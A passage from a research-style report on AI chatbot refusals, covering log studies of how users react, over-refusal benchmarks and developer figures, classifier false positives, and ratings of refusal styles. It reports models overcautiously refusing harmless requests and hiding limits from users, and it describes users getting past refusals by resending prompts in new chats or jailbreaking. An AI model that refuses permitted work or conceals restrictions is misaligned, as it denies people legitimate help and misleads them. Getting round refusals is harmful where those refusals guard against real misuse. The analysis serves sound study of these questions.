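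Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, made that adjustment by using the randomness in how models write. A chatbot generates its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for a television episode based on the film *Encanto* appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused it nine times and answered it once. The request can't explain the difference, so comparing what users do after a refusal with what they do after an answer is close to running an experiment.

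The method starts with an AI judge, which labels the model's first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not. Kireyev then keeps only the conversations whose opening prompt gets at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, since that is where refusals mostly happen. The outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. The quantity to estimate is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

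Here T = 1 means the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user sends another message after the refusal and 0 if not. Y(0) is 1 if the user would have sent another message had the model answered instead, and 0 if not. E is the average, so τ is the average effect of refusals on the chance that the user sends another message, among conversations where the model refused.

Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused request, so it has to be estimated from similar requests that the model answered. There are too few exact duplicates to rely on matching alone, so Kireyev trained a statistical model to predict, from a prompt's content and risk score, how likely a user was to continue after an answer. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the predicted chance was 29%. The user left, so that conversation counts as a loss of 0.29. The average of these gaps over all refused requests, corrected for prediction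 errors on answered ones, is a drop of 13.4 percentage points for this version of GPT-4.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in 19 combinations of model and log, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. Some WildChat samples came from general traffic, and others only from prompts with a risk score above the cutoff.

| Model and log | Change in chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
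|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
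| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat or safety training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal clearly made another message less likely, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. These drops are large, given that many users send only one message anyway. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Kireyev's figures imply that a refusal cut the chance of another message from about 28% to about 14%. In the other six cases, the effect could be zero.

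The same version of GPT-4o appears twice in the table, with a drop of 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other. The effect therefore depends partly on who is using the model and what they want from it, so the table is a poor guide to which model's refusals put people off most.

The method's weak point is its assumption that prompt content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A feature of the wording that neither measure picks up could bias the result. In six of the 13 cases, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the finding, which seems unlikely. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second AI judge, the larger drops held up, but the one for Vicuna-13b was no longer distinguishable from zero.

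The wording of a refusal may also affect whether users continue. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals cut the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6, although the intervals around these estimates overlap. The direction of the difference is at least consistent with *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), in which direct refusals drew the most negative ratings.

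### What users who stay do next

Across the 13 cases, the models refused 22,242 opening requests, and users sent another message in the same conversation after 3,046 of them, or about 14%. Kireyev had an AI judge sort these messages. About 13% were blank. Of the rest, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and 20% used jailbreaks or pressure such as threats. About 10% moved on to a new topic, and 8% complained without trying again.

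Overall, users tried again in the same conversation after about 9% of refusals, or 11% if the blank messages count as attempts. They used jailbreaks or pressure after only about 2%. Immediate attempts to override a refusal are therefore uncommon, even though these logs come from people unusually interested in what chatbots will do.

Refusals seem to make users who continue the conversation more combative. Jailbreaks and pressure made up 20% of the next messages after a refusal, compared with 6.5% after an ordinary answer. Complaints rose from 1% to 8%. Unlike the main estimates, this comparison does not match similar prompts, so some of the increase may come from differences in the requests. People who ask for something a model is likely to refuse may also be more willing to use a jailbreak.

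GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model for which refusals might have led to more messages. The estimate is very uncertain because a fairly small number of people sent many of the conversations, often with nearly the same prompt. Kireyev attributes the possible increase to these persistent users rather than to the model itself. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were blank, which amounts to asking the model to try again. Of the rest, 78% pursued the refused request in some form. In a separate estimate, which directly paired refused prompts with similar answered ones, the increase was 7.0 points. When Kireyev paired only prompts from different users, the estimated increase fell to 1.9 points, and the true figure could easily be zero.

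So a refusal can have opposite effects on different people. Most leave the conversation, while a few keep pushing, so the average effect can be near zero even if almost everyone is affected. The two groups resemble casual and practised pirates, although the logs don't show whether the persistent users had more experience or just wanted the output more.

### Story prompts across conversations

Kireyev's outcome measure covers only a single conversation. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, followed users across conversations, using 275,635 story requests in WildChat. They broke each prompt into overlapping three-word sequences and grouped prompts that shared at least half of their combined sequences. Within each group, they linked every prompt to the earlier one it most resembled. They call the result an edit tree, which begins with one prompt and branches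 as the user changes the plot, renames a character or goes back to an older version.

The researchers built 24,291 of these trees. In 94.2% of the links, the later prompt was in a different conversation from the earlier one, so an analyst who looked at each conversation separately would have missed them. People who wanted another version of a story usually opened a new chat and pasted in an edited prompt.

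Models refused about 23% of prompts with sexual, fetish or crude bodily content and 1.9% of the rest. When users sent another version of a sensitive prompt after a refusal, they repeated the same text within two hours in 17% of cases, compared with 8% after a reply that was not a refusal. The comparison is between prompts from the same users, so the difference isn't simply due to impatient people being refused more often.

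Judging by the 8% baseline, about half of the resends after refusals might have happened anyway, because people who like a story often run the same prompt again to get a different one. The 17% counts only occasions when the user sent another version. It leaves out people who gave up, so it isn't the share of all refusals that led to a resend.

For the average user, about 36% of resends avoided a second refusal. Among people who had tried resending both in a new conversation and in the same one, 28% succeeded in the new conversation and 7% in the same one. The study doesn't establish why, but in the same conversation the model can see its earlier refusal and may follow it. Users who notice the difference have a practical reason to start a new conversation after a refusal, whatever they think of the rule.

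The same randomness that makes Kireyev's method possible also encourages this. If a model refuses a prompt nine times and answers it once, the user learns that the refusals don't follow a firm rule. That raises s, the chance of success, because another try may work. It may also lower m, the felt obligation to comply, since Tyler's research suggests that people expect an authority to apply its rules consistently. Researchers can't separate these two effects using the logs. A novelist who resends her stabbing scene may think the first refusal was a mistake, or she may only have learned that a second try often works.

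Users who made long runs of edits, however, were mostly looking for more of the same material rather than responding to refusals. Among people who wrote both explicit and other stories, the explicit trees were 1.78 times as large. When Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at trees with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large, so b in the formula was high before any model refused these users.

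### Jailbreaks at the start

In 83.1% of the edit trees that contained a jailbreak, the opening prompt was already one. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that users typically jailbreak from the start, not in reaction to a refusal. If so, many of these users decided to get round the restriction before it had stopped them on that story, and a politer or better explained refusal would have come too late to change their minds.

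But the method of building the trees probably inflates the figure. Suppose a user sends a 60-word story request, gets a refusal, and sends it again with 200 words of jailbreak text in front. The first prompt has 58 three-word sequences and the second has 258, so they share only about 22% of their combined sequences, well below the cutoff of half. Unless some intermediate version connects them, the second prompt starts a new tree, and a jailbreak written in direct response to a refusal looks like the user's first prompt.

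Even when a user opens a conversation with a jailbreak, an earlier refusal may have prompted it. A user whose plain requests failed last week may start this week with the jailbreak that finally worked, much as a pirate who has learned the software no longer checks the price of the legal copy. Other people may copy a jailbreak from a forum without ever having been refused. Deshmukh and colleagues found near-identical prompts coming from many different internet addresses. They think people may have passed the prompts around online, but consider it simpler to suppose that one person was using several networks.

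If people learn to jailbreak because a chatbot refused their harmless requests, reducing mistaken refusals would mean fewer people learn. It would make little difference if they copy a jailbreak out of curiosity or to get forbidden material. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first use of a chatbot onward to tell these cases apart, and neither log study does that.

### Leaving the conversation without giving up

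Kireyev finds that refusals drive people away, while Deshmukh and colleagues find that they lead some people to try again. Both can be right, because a user who opens a new chat and pastes in the same prompt appears in Kireyev's data as having left, and the new chat appears as a separate conversation.

People may often resend a prompt in a new conversation. In Kireyev's three largest WildChat samples, between 77% and 84% of the closely matched pairs of prompts came from the same internet address, so many of the near-duplicates that serve as a natural experiment are probably one person sending a prompt again. If someone sends a prompt in ten conversations, is refused in the first nine, and gets an answer in the tenth and continues there, she adds nine departures after a refusal and one continuation after an answer to the data. It then looks as if refusals discouraged her, when in fact she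 persisted until she got what she wanted.

Kireyev acknowledges that repeat users break the assumption that conversations don't affect each other. The study widens its confidence intervals to allow for these users, but that doesn't remove the problem. The safest reading of the drops of 3 to 17 points is that refusals make people leave the conversation. Nobody has measured how many of them give up on the request and how many take it elsewhere.

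The finding that 94.2% of linked story prompts crossed conversations doesn't settle the question either. That figure covers every kind of edit, including renaming a character, and doesn't measure retries after a refusal separately. Story writers may also be more likely than other users to start over, since they often want a fresh version.

The British survey fits this picture reasonably well. Two thirds of the people who had met a refusal had tried to get round one at some time, while users in the logs tried again in the same conversation after about one refusal in ten. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts anyone who has ever tried, even if they usually accept refusals. That can't explain all of it, because just over half of the refused people in the survey remembered only one refusal. They had probably forgotten others that they accepted, and some of their attempts may have been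 in a new chat.

Refusals therefore cause some circumvention. The clearest evidence is that resends rose from 8% to 17% among the same users, which differences between users can't easily explain. Most of these attempts are minor, such as sending the same words again. There is much less evidence that refusals lead ordinary users to write jailbreaks, and the people who use jailbreaks most may have arrived intending to.

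Neither log study recorded why users tried again after a refusal. A user who thinks a refusal is unfair can leave the same record as one who thinks it is reasonable but still wants the story. The 8% of messages that complained without trying again come closest to objections on principle, but they were not attempts to get round the refusal.

### Who is in the logs

Everyone in WildChat chose a site that published their conversations in exchange for free access. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that the site may have attracted people with technical skills, or people who wanted to send disallowed prompts anonymously. Some may have come because another chatbot had already refused them, in which case their first logged prompt was a second attempt. LMSYS-Chat-1M drew many visitors who wanted to test models, which often includes finding out what a model will refuse. Kireyev warns against assuming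 the effects are the same size in consumer products.

The models are also old. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and Kireyev's WildChat samples end in July 2025, with GPT-4.1-mini as the newest model. Resending a refused prompt may work less often on a current model if its refusals are more consistent, or if a misuse classifier blocks the same text every time. Users of these free research sites also had little to fear from a penalty. Someone whose work depends on a paid account has more to lose by resending a refused prompt repeatedly, because the provider can restrict or suspend the account.

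## How often refusals are misplaced

A user who resends a refused prompt may be right that the refusal was a mistake. Developers' own tests suggest that some current models refuse fewer than 2% of harmless requests. But those tests leave out separate filters, which have blocked nearly everything in some subjects. Even an accurate filter can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones. A refusal that follows the provider's policy can also be misplaced if the policy covers things it shouldn't.

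### Counting mistaken refusals

Testers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 of them. One is "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", which a model may refuse because it mentions crime. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on such prompts, so testers usually send harmful ones as well. An AI judge often labels the responses.

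Cui and colleagues ran OR-Bench on 32 models. Pattison and colleagues report that the models that were safer on harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Developers seem to have made models safer partly by having them refuse anything that looked risky.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a tighter test because it changes only the risky part of the prompt. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. One task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is an ordinary human protein in the first version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls in the third. A difference in refusals between the versions should therefore come from the target.

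Nineteen models received each prompt five times in May 2026, and AI judges labeled the responses. About 30% were refusals. Including empty responses and those that helped but left out important parts raises the figure to 47%, so an over-refusal rate depends a good deal on what the judge counts. A scientist who needed the missing part would probably count an incomplete response.

Individual models refused anywhere from under 1% to about 95% of the prompts. A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused almost nothing, but they also refused fewer than 10% of attempts on a separate set of 15 requests that any well-designed model should decline. Grok 4.20 refused all of those and was also the best at telling the three versions apart. The measure here is

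J = refusal rate on the riskiest versions − refusal rate on the harmless versions

and Grok 4.20 scored 0.787 out of a possible 1. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', although it was no better at catching the riskiest versions. It must therefore have been refusing more of the harmless ones.

One weakness of J is that it gives a model a higher score for refusing the riskiest versions, even though those prompts also describe legitimate research. A laboratory working on an antidote to the toxin would count the same refusal as a mistake.

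### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, gives over-refusal rates for several recent models, meaning how often each refused harmless prompts. The prompts touch on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through its API, the direct connection software developers use, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, where standing instructions add safety guidance.

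| Model | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts handled safely, API | Harmful prompts handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The standing instructions on claude.ai make every model safer on harmful prompts, but they also make it refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench found the same trade-off. Fable 5 does better than Sonnet 5 in all four columns, though, so a more capable model can improve on both counts.

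OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Adding the filters

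Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the misuse classifiers it uses in its products. This matters a lot for Fable 5, which launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. The very low over-refusal rates in its system card count only the model's own refusals, not the questions the classifiers blocked.

A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of what users experienced. The testers sent Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam for AI models, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

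| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5 blocked 36% of the test's questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. That figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the mix of subjects. In the four subjects with any blocks, the rate was 72%. The test had only fifteen questions per subject, but that would probably be enough for a school biology teacher to conclude that the model was useless for her lessons.

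At about the same time, Anthropic's launch figures looked much better. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company saying that in more than 95% of sessions, no request went to a less capable model. The two results are compatible because most people weren't asking about biology, and the average refusal rate across all users can be low even when a few groups are refused constantly.

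The outside test found no blocks in cybersecurity, but people who work in the field reported them. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to her subject, including a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a block. The classifiers may respond more to practical tasks than to textbook questions. Anthropic says it trains its cybersecurity classifiers mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, which would fit this explanation.

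In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 still doesn't answer requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests about as well as the old one, as Anthropic says it generally does, then roughly 85% of the original switches were triggered by requests that the company was later willing to let Fable 5 answer.

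Fable 5.1, released in September, also blocks less defensive security work than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic measured this on real requests sent to earlier models. An AI grader picked out the purely defensive sessions, and the company then checked how many of them each model's classifiers would have stopped. This is a better test than invented prompts, but only a provider can run it, since nobody else has the requests.

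### What the tests miss

Most over-refusal tests use prompts written for the purpose, so their rates don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary requests. The rates may be too high, because prompts chosen to look dangerous probably draw more refusals than everyday requests do, or too low, because developers can train models to answer well-known test prompts. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its safety tests do not represent average use, because it built the tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly.

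Anthropic's over-refusal figures also come from single prompts, but some refusals develop over a conversation. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. The model refused, and kept refusing after he explained that it was fiction. When he sent the same prompts in a new conversation, it went along with the story. A test that sent his opening prompt once might have recorded either result.

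In a poll in Grush's article, 36% of 168 readers said Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% reported no problems. People with a grievance are more likely to click on an article like that, so the poll doesn't measure how common the problem is.

Tests can also miss restrictions that users don't see. Fable 5 originally had limits on help with developing advanced AI models, and Anthropic did not tell users when the limits applied. After complaints, the company apologized and made them visible, Fortune (2026) reports. A judge looking for refusals would not have counted a reply that was only worse than it could have been.

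A deeper problem is that people can disagree about what counts as "harmless". In Anthropic's tests of harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 lost marks for an answer about injecting drugs that declined to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. The company says it grades strictly on purpose and that many such answers discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might well think the answer was right. If so, a refusal would have scored higher despite being the worse response.

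Whether a refusal counts as a mistake can also change suddenly when the policy does. Fable 5's rules did not allow every user to search source code for security flaws, but Anthropic permits it on Opus 5 at every level of access. The same refusal would follow the policy on Fable 5 but be an over-refusal on Opus 5, even though the request's risk is the same.

Judging a model by its provider's policy also lets the provider decide what people may ask. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, discusses the journalist Arthur Holland Michel's argument that better refusals would also be better at suppressing ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. Weidener and colleagues cite the example of Chinese models, which refuse far more politically sensitive questions in Chinese than other models do. If a company's policy forbids such questions, none of those refusals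 is an over-refusal under that policy, but many users would call all of them misplaced.

### An accurate filter can stop mostly harmless requests

Even a perfect test of over-refusal would measure only the chance that a filter refuses a harmless request. The chance that a refused request was harmless can be very different. This second number matters to users, and anyone deciding how to treat refused users needs to know it.

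Suppose people send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

In this invented example, 4,995 of the 5,945 refused requests (84%) were harmless. The catch rate is realistic, since Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have got past the model's own training.

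In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, then

share of refused requests that are harmless = f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + dh]

The result depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, about 34% of refusals would be of harmless requests. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, 98% would be. In the original example, the filter would have to refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests for harmful ones to make up even half of its refusals.

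About five in six of the requests this filter refuses are harmless, even though it makes the right decision 99.5% of the time and stops nearly all the harmful requests. The people who sent the harmless requests know that they meant no harm. Users whose requests are answered don't notice the filter, so most people who have an opinion about it have had a harmless request refused.

Mistaken refusals are also more common on some subjects than others. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests are harmless biology questions, and that all 4,995 mistakes are among them. The filter's overall error rate would still be 0.5%, but it would refuse about half of a biologist's questions. This is roughly what happened with Fable 5, which ran normally in most sessions but was unusable for school biology.

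If a model mistakenly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, and each request carries the same risk, a person has about a 39% chance of at least one mistaken refusal in 100 harmless requests. After about 220 requests, the chance is two thirds. In Xu and colleagues' survey, the same share of people had met a refusal of something they considered legitimate, so their answers don't have to mean that models refuse harmless requests often.

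Fewer than 84% of the people who try to get round this filter may want something harmless, because people with a harmful purpose may be more determined. If half of the refused harmful requests led to a retry, and only a tenth of the harmless ones did, there would be 475 harmful retries and about 500 harmless ones. A provider would then be wrong about half the time whether it treated every retry as an attack or as an innocent correction.

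### The providers' reply

Providers accept some mistaken refusals in order to stop rare but severe misuse. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it deliberately blocks a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company says it knew the biology filter would frustrate legitimate users. But it judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and that the alternative to the filter was delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months.

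Anthropic also argues that legitimate work is hard to separate from harmful work in biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. To make a live vaccine, they have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A person who wants to do harm can describe the work as research, and a filter that checks only the description may not distinguish it from real research.

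The filter in the example above refuses about 5.3 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. This argument therefore works there if stopping a harmful request does more than 5.3 times as much good as a mistaken refusal does harm. For help with a biological weapon it obviously does, and the same would be true if the ratio were 5,000 to one.

Widening the filter blocks many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one than this average suggests. If a wider filter catches 96% of harmful requests instead of 95%, but raises the rate of mistaken refusals from 0.5% to 1%, it stops ten more harmful requests and 4,995 more harmless ones. That is about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one, which could still be worthwhile for a catastrophic risk but would be unreasonable for most others.

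A mistaken refusal also does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a biology question, Opus 5 usually answers it, and that is probably good enough for a student's homework. A refusal does more harm when the model is running a long task on its own. Weidener and colleagues point out that in research that chains several steps together, a refusal at any step ends the whole job.

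They also regard it as an open question whether cautious filters prevent much harm in biology or mostly hinder research. Published over-refusal rates can't settle this because they count mistaken refusals but not failed attacks. Anthropic knew more than its critics about what Fable 5 could do, and a broad filter at launch seems defensible as a temporary measure. The 85% cut in August supports both the critics' complaint that most of the blocks were unnecessary and the company's claim that it was using the broad filter while it built a better one.

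This does little to justify the refusal of Grush's story about aliens. At worst, the story could have offended some religious readers, so the argument from catastrophe doesn't apply.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Over-refusal tests look at whether a request is dangerous. Pattison and colleagues studied requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience. The user might be a journalist trying to get round an authoritarian government's censorship, or a tenant whose housing association discriminates against families. They call it "blind refusal" when a model declines to help regardless of whether the rule is defensible.

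An AI model wrote 1,290 cases for the study, covering 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords and clubs. In most, the rule was defective in one of the ways described in the first section, such as being made without authority or applied unfairly. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair and a model should refuse. Other AI checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule, or where the user's method gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and approved 98%.

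The researchers sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each reply gave advice the user could act on, refused outright, or deflected by offering sympathy or alternatives. Refusals and deflections together made up 75.4% of 19,430 replies about bad rules.

The models did distinguish somewhat between bad and fair rules, helping with 24.6% of requests to get round bad rules and 4.2% of requests to get round fair ones. Some of the refusals may have had another reason, because 57.4% of the bad-rule cases involved information that could be dangerous in itself, such as information about computer security. In the other cases, models still refused 59.6% of the time, but the gap between bad and fair rules was wider, at 33 percentage points. So a rule's legitimacy affects the answer more when the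 request raises no separate danger.

Models differed widely in how often they helped users evade bad rules. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of these requests, and letting the model reason before answering made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. It was mostly more permissive generally, though the gap between its rates for bad and fair rules was also larger than average.

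According to the judge, models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 56.5% of refusals. That figure is probably too high, because two people who checked a sample found that the judge gave models too much credit for engaging with the issue. A model could also count as engaging if it considered the objection to the rule and rejected it. The judge's findings that a model had not engaged are more reliable, because the reviewers nearly always agreed with them. In over 40% of refusals, the model never considered whether the rule deserved to be followed.

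The 75.4% figure also needs careful interpretation. Users in the test requests wanted to break the rule, not challenge it, and a reply that suggested an appeal or a lawyer counted as a deflection, even though that would be good advice for some tenants. The cases state the facts that make the rule unfair, but a model talking to an actual tenant has only her account and can't check whether the landlord really discriminates or whether she has left something out. A policy of helping anyone who gives a good enough reason would also help people who invent one.

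The rules in this study come from third parties, not from the providers that place restrictions on models. If a provider's policy allows its model to help a tenant evade a discriminatory rule, refusing her is an over-refusal. If the policy requires the model to stay out of such disputes, the refusal complies with it, and the objection is to the policy itself. Either way, the study gives fairly good evidence that refusals are only loosely related to a rule's legitimacy. It gives no evidence about how users respond, because its tenants and journalists were invented. A real tenant might conclude that the model had sided with her landlord and feel less bound by its other restrictions, or she might ask a different model.

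## Which restrictions and refusals users accept

The blind-refusal study used invented tenants and journalists, but researchers have also asked real people which refusals they mind. People object less when the request is clearly harmful, or when the chatbot offers something useful or at least a specific reason, but they still usually prefer an answer. Most of this evidence is ratings and votes, which measure whether people like a refusal but not whether they respect it. The studies that track behavior come from social media, where people who felt fairly treated were somewhat less likely to break the rules again.

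### Topics on which people tolerate refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The categories included technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as checking today's gold price, and ethical refusals, which turn a request down on grounds of safety, law or propriety.

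Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. After adjusting for the competing models and the length of their answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Neither kind of refusal gives users what they asked for, so the gap suggests that people dislike being refused on principle as well as not getting an answer. But the two kinds also follow different prompts, so users' expectations may explain part of the gap. Someone who asks for today's gold price, for example, may half expect the model not to know it.

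Pasch then ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags risky content. The tool did not flag about 70% of them, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

| Topic of refused prompt | Prompts | Refusal won | Tie | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41 | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| Illegal activity | 443 | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| Harassment | 98 | 11% | 44% | 45% |
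| Violence | 234 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 42 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 38% | 55% |

When the prompt concerned illegal activity, visitors preferred the other answer only about a third of the time. For violent and sexual prompts, they preferred it more than half the time, about as often as for prompts that were not flagged. People may accept that a chatbot shouldn't help with crimes but see no reason for it to refuse an adult a violent story.

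These figures are too weak to establish that, though. Both models will often refuse the same dangerous prompt, which leaves the visitor no real answer to prefer. This produces more ties and fewer losses even if the visitor dislikes both refusals, and the figures by topic don't adjust for it. Two of the categories also contain only about 40 prompts each, and the results for violent and sexual prompts are identical in every column, which may be a copying error.

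Visitors who vote are also judging an answer rather than a rule. A visitor who asks how to pick a lock may vote for the model that explains it, yet accept that a company could reasonably forbid the explanation.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues asked 480 American adults which of four kinds of request chatbots should refuse: those that invite offensive language, those on dangerous or sensitive topics, those that invade someone's privacy, and those that lead to false information. Tolerance differed between the four. But when they rated particular responses, the kind of request explained only about 0.5% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the response, while the way the chatbot responded explained 22%. People may have opinions about what chatbots should refuse in general but still judge a particular refusal mostly by how the chatbot refuses.

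Neither study polled a representative sample of the public, so they can't show how many people would support a given restriction.

### Flat refusals, explanations and vague answers

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of refusal styles. It reports two studies, one on things a model can't do and one on things its policy forbids. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked refusals that steered them toward something else.

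Zheng and colleagues' larger experiment compared five types of chatbot response. In a flat refusal, the chatbot says only that it can't answer. In an explained refusal, it also gives the reason. In a redirection, it declines but suggests a related, safer topic. In what the researchers call partial compliance, it gives general information on the subject but nothing specific enough to act on, and doesn't mention that anything is missing. The fifth type is a full answer.

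Each participant put eight questions to chatbots and received responses written in advance. The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers supplied a purpose for each one. One participant might ask about experiments with household chemicals as a science teacher, and another might ask the same thing as someone planning to cause a dangerous reaction. Half the participants got full answers to their harmless requests and some form of refusal for their harmful ones. For the other half it was the reverse. They rated every response on seven-point scales, which gives 3,840 sets of ratings. The researchers' regression results imply these averages:

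| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| General answer, nothing to act on | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

Users reacted much less negatively to a general answer than to any open refusal. Compared with a full answer, a general answer lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.45. Adding an explanation to a flat refusal also helped, but it mainly improved transparency. Users felt they better understood why the chatbot had refused, but they were still almost as frustrated.

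Participants rated the general answers slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason, although the researchers had designed the general answers to be vague and to create an illusion of compliance. People are unlikely to resent a restriction they don't notice, but they may feel deceived if they find out later, as users did when they learned that Fable 5 had hidden limits on help with AI development. The experiment didn't include a general answer that openly states what it leaves out, which might score lower at first but be less likely to make users feel deceived later.

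People also seem to judge a refusal partly by whether there was a good reason for it. Participants rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points less appropriate when their purpose was harmless than when it was harmful. The gap was smaller for explained refusals (0.6 points) and redirections (0.3 points), while general answers scored 0.2 points higher when the purpose was harmless.

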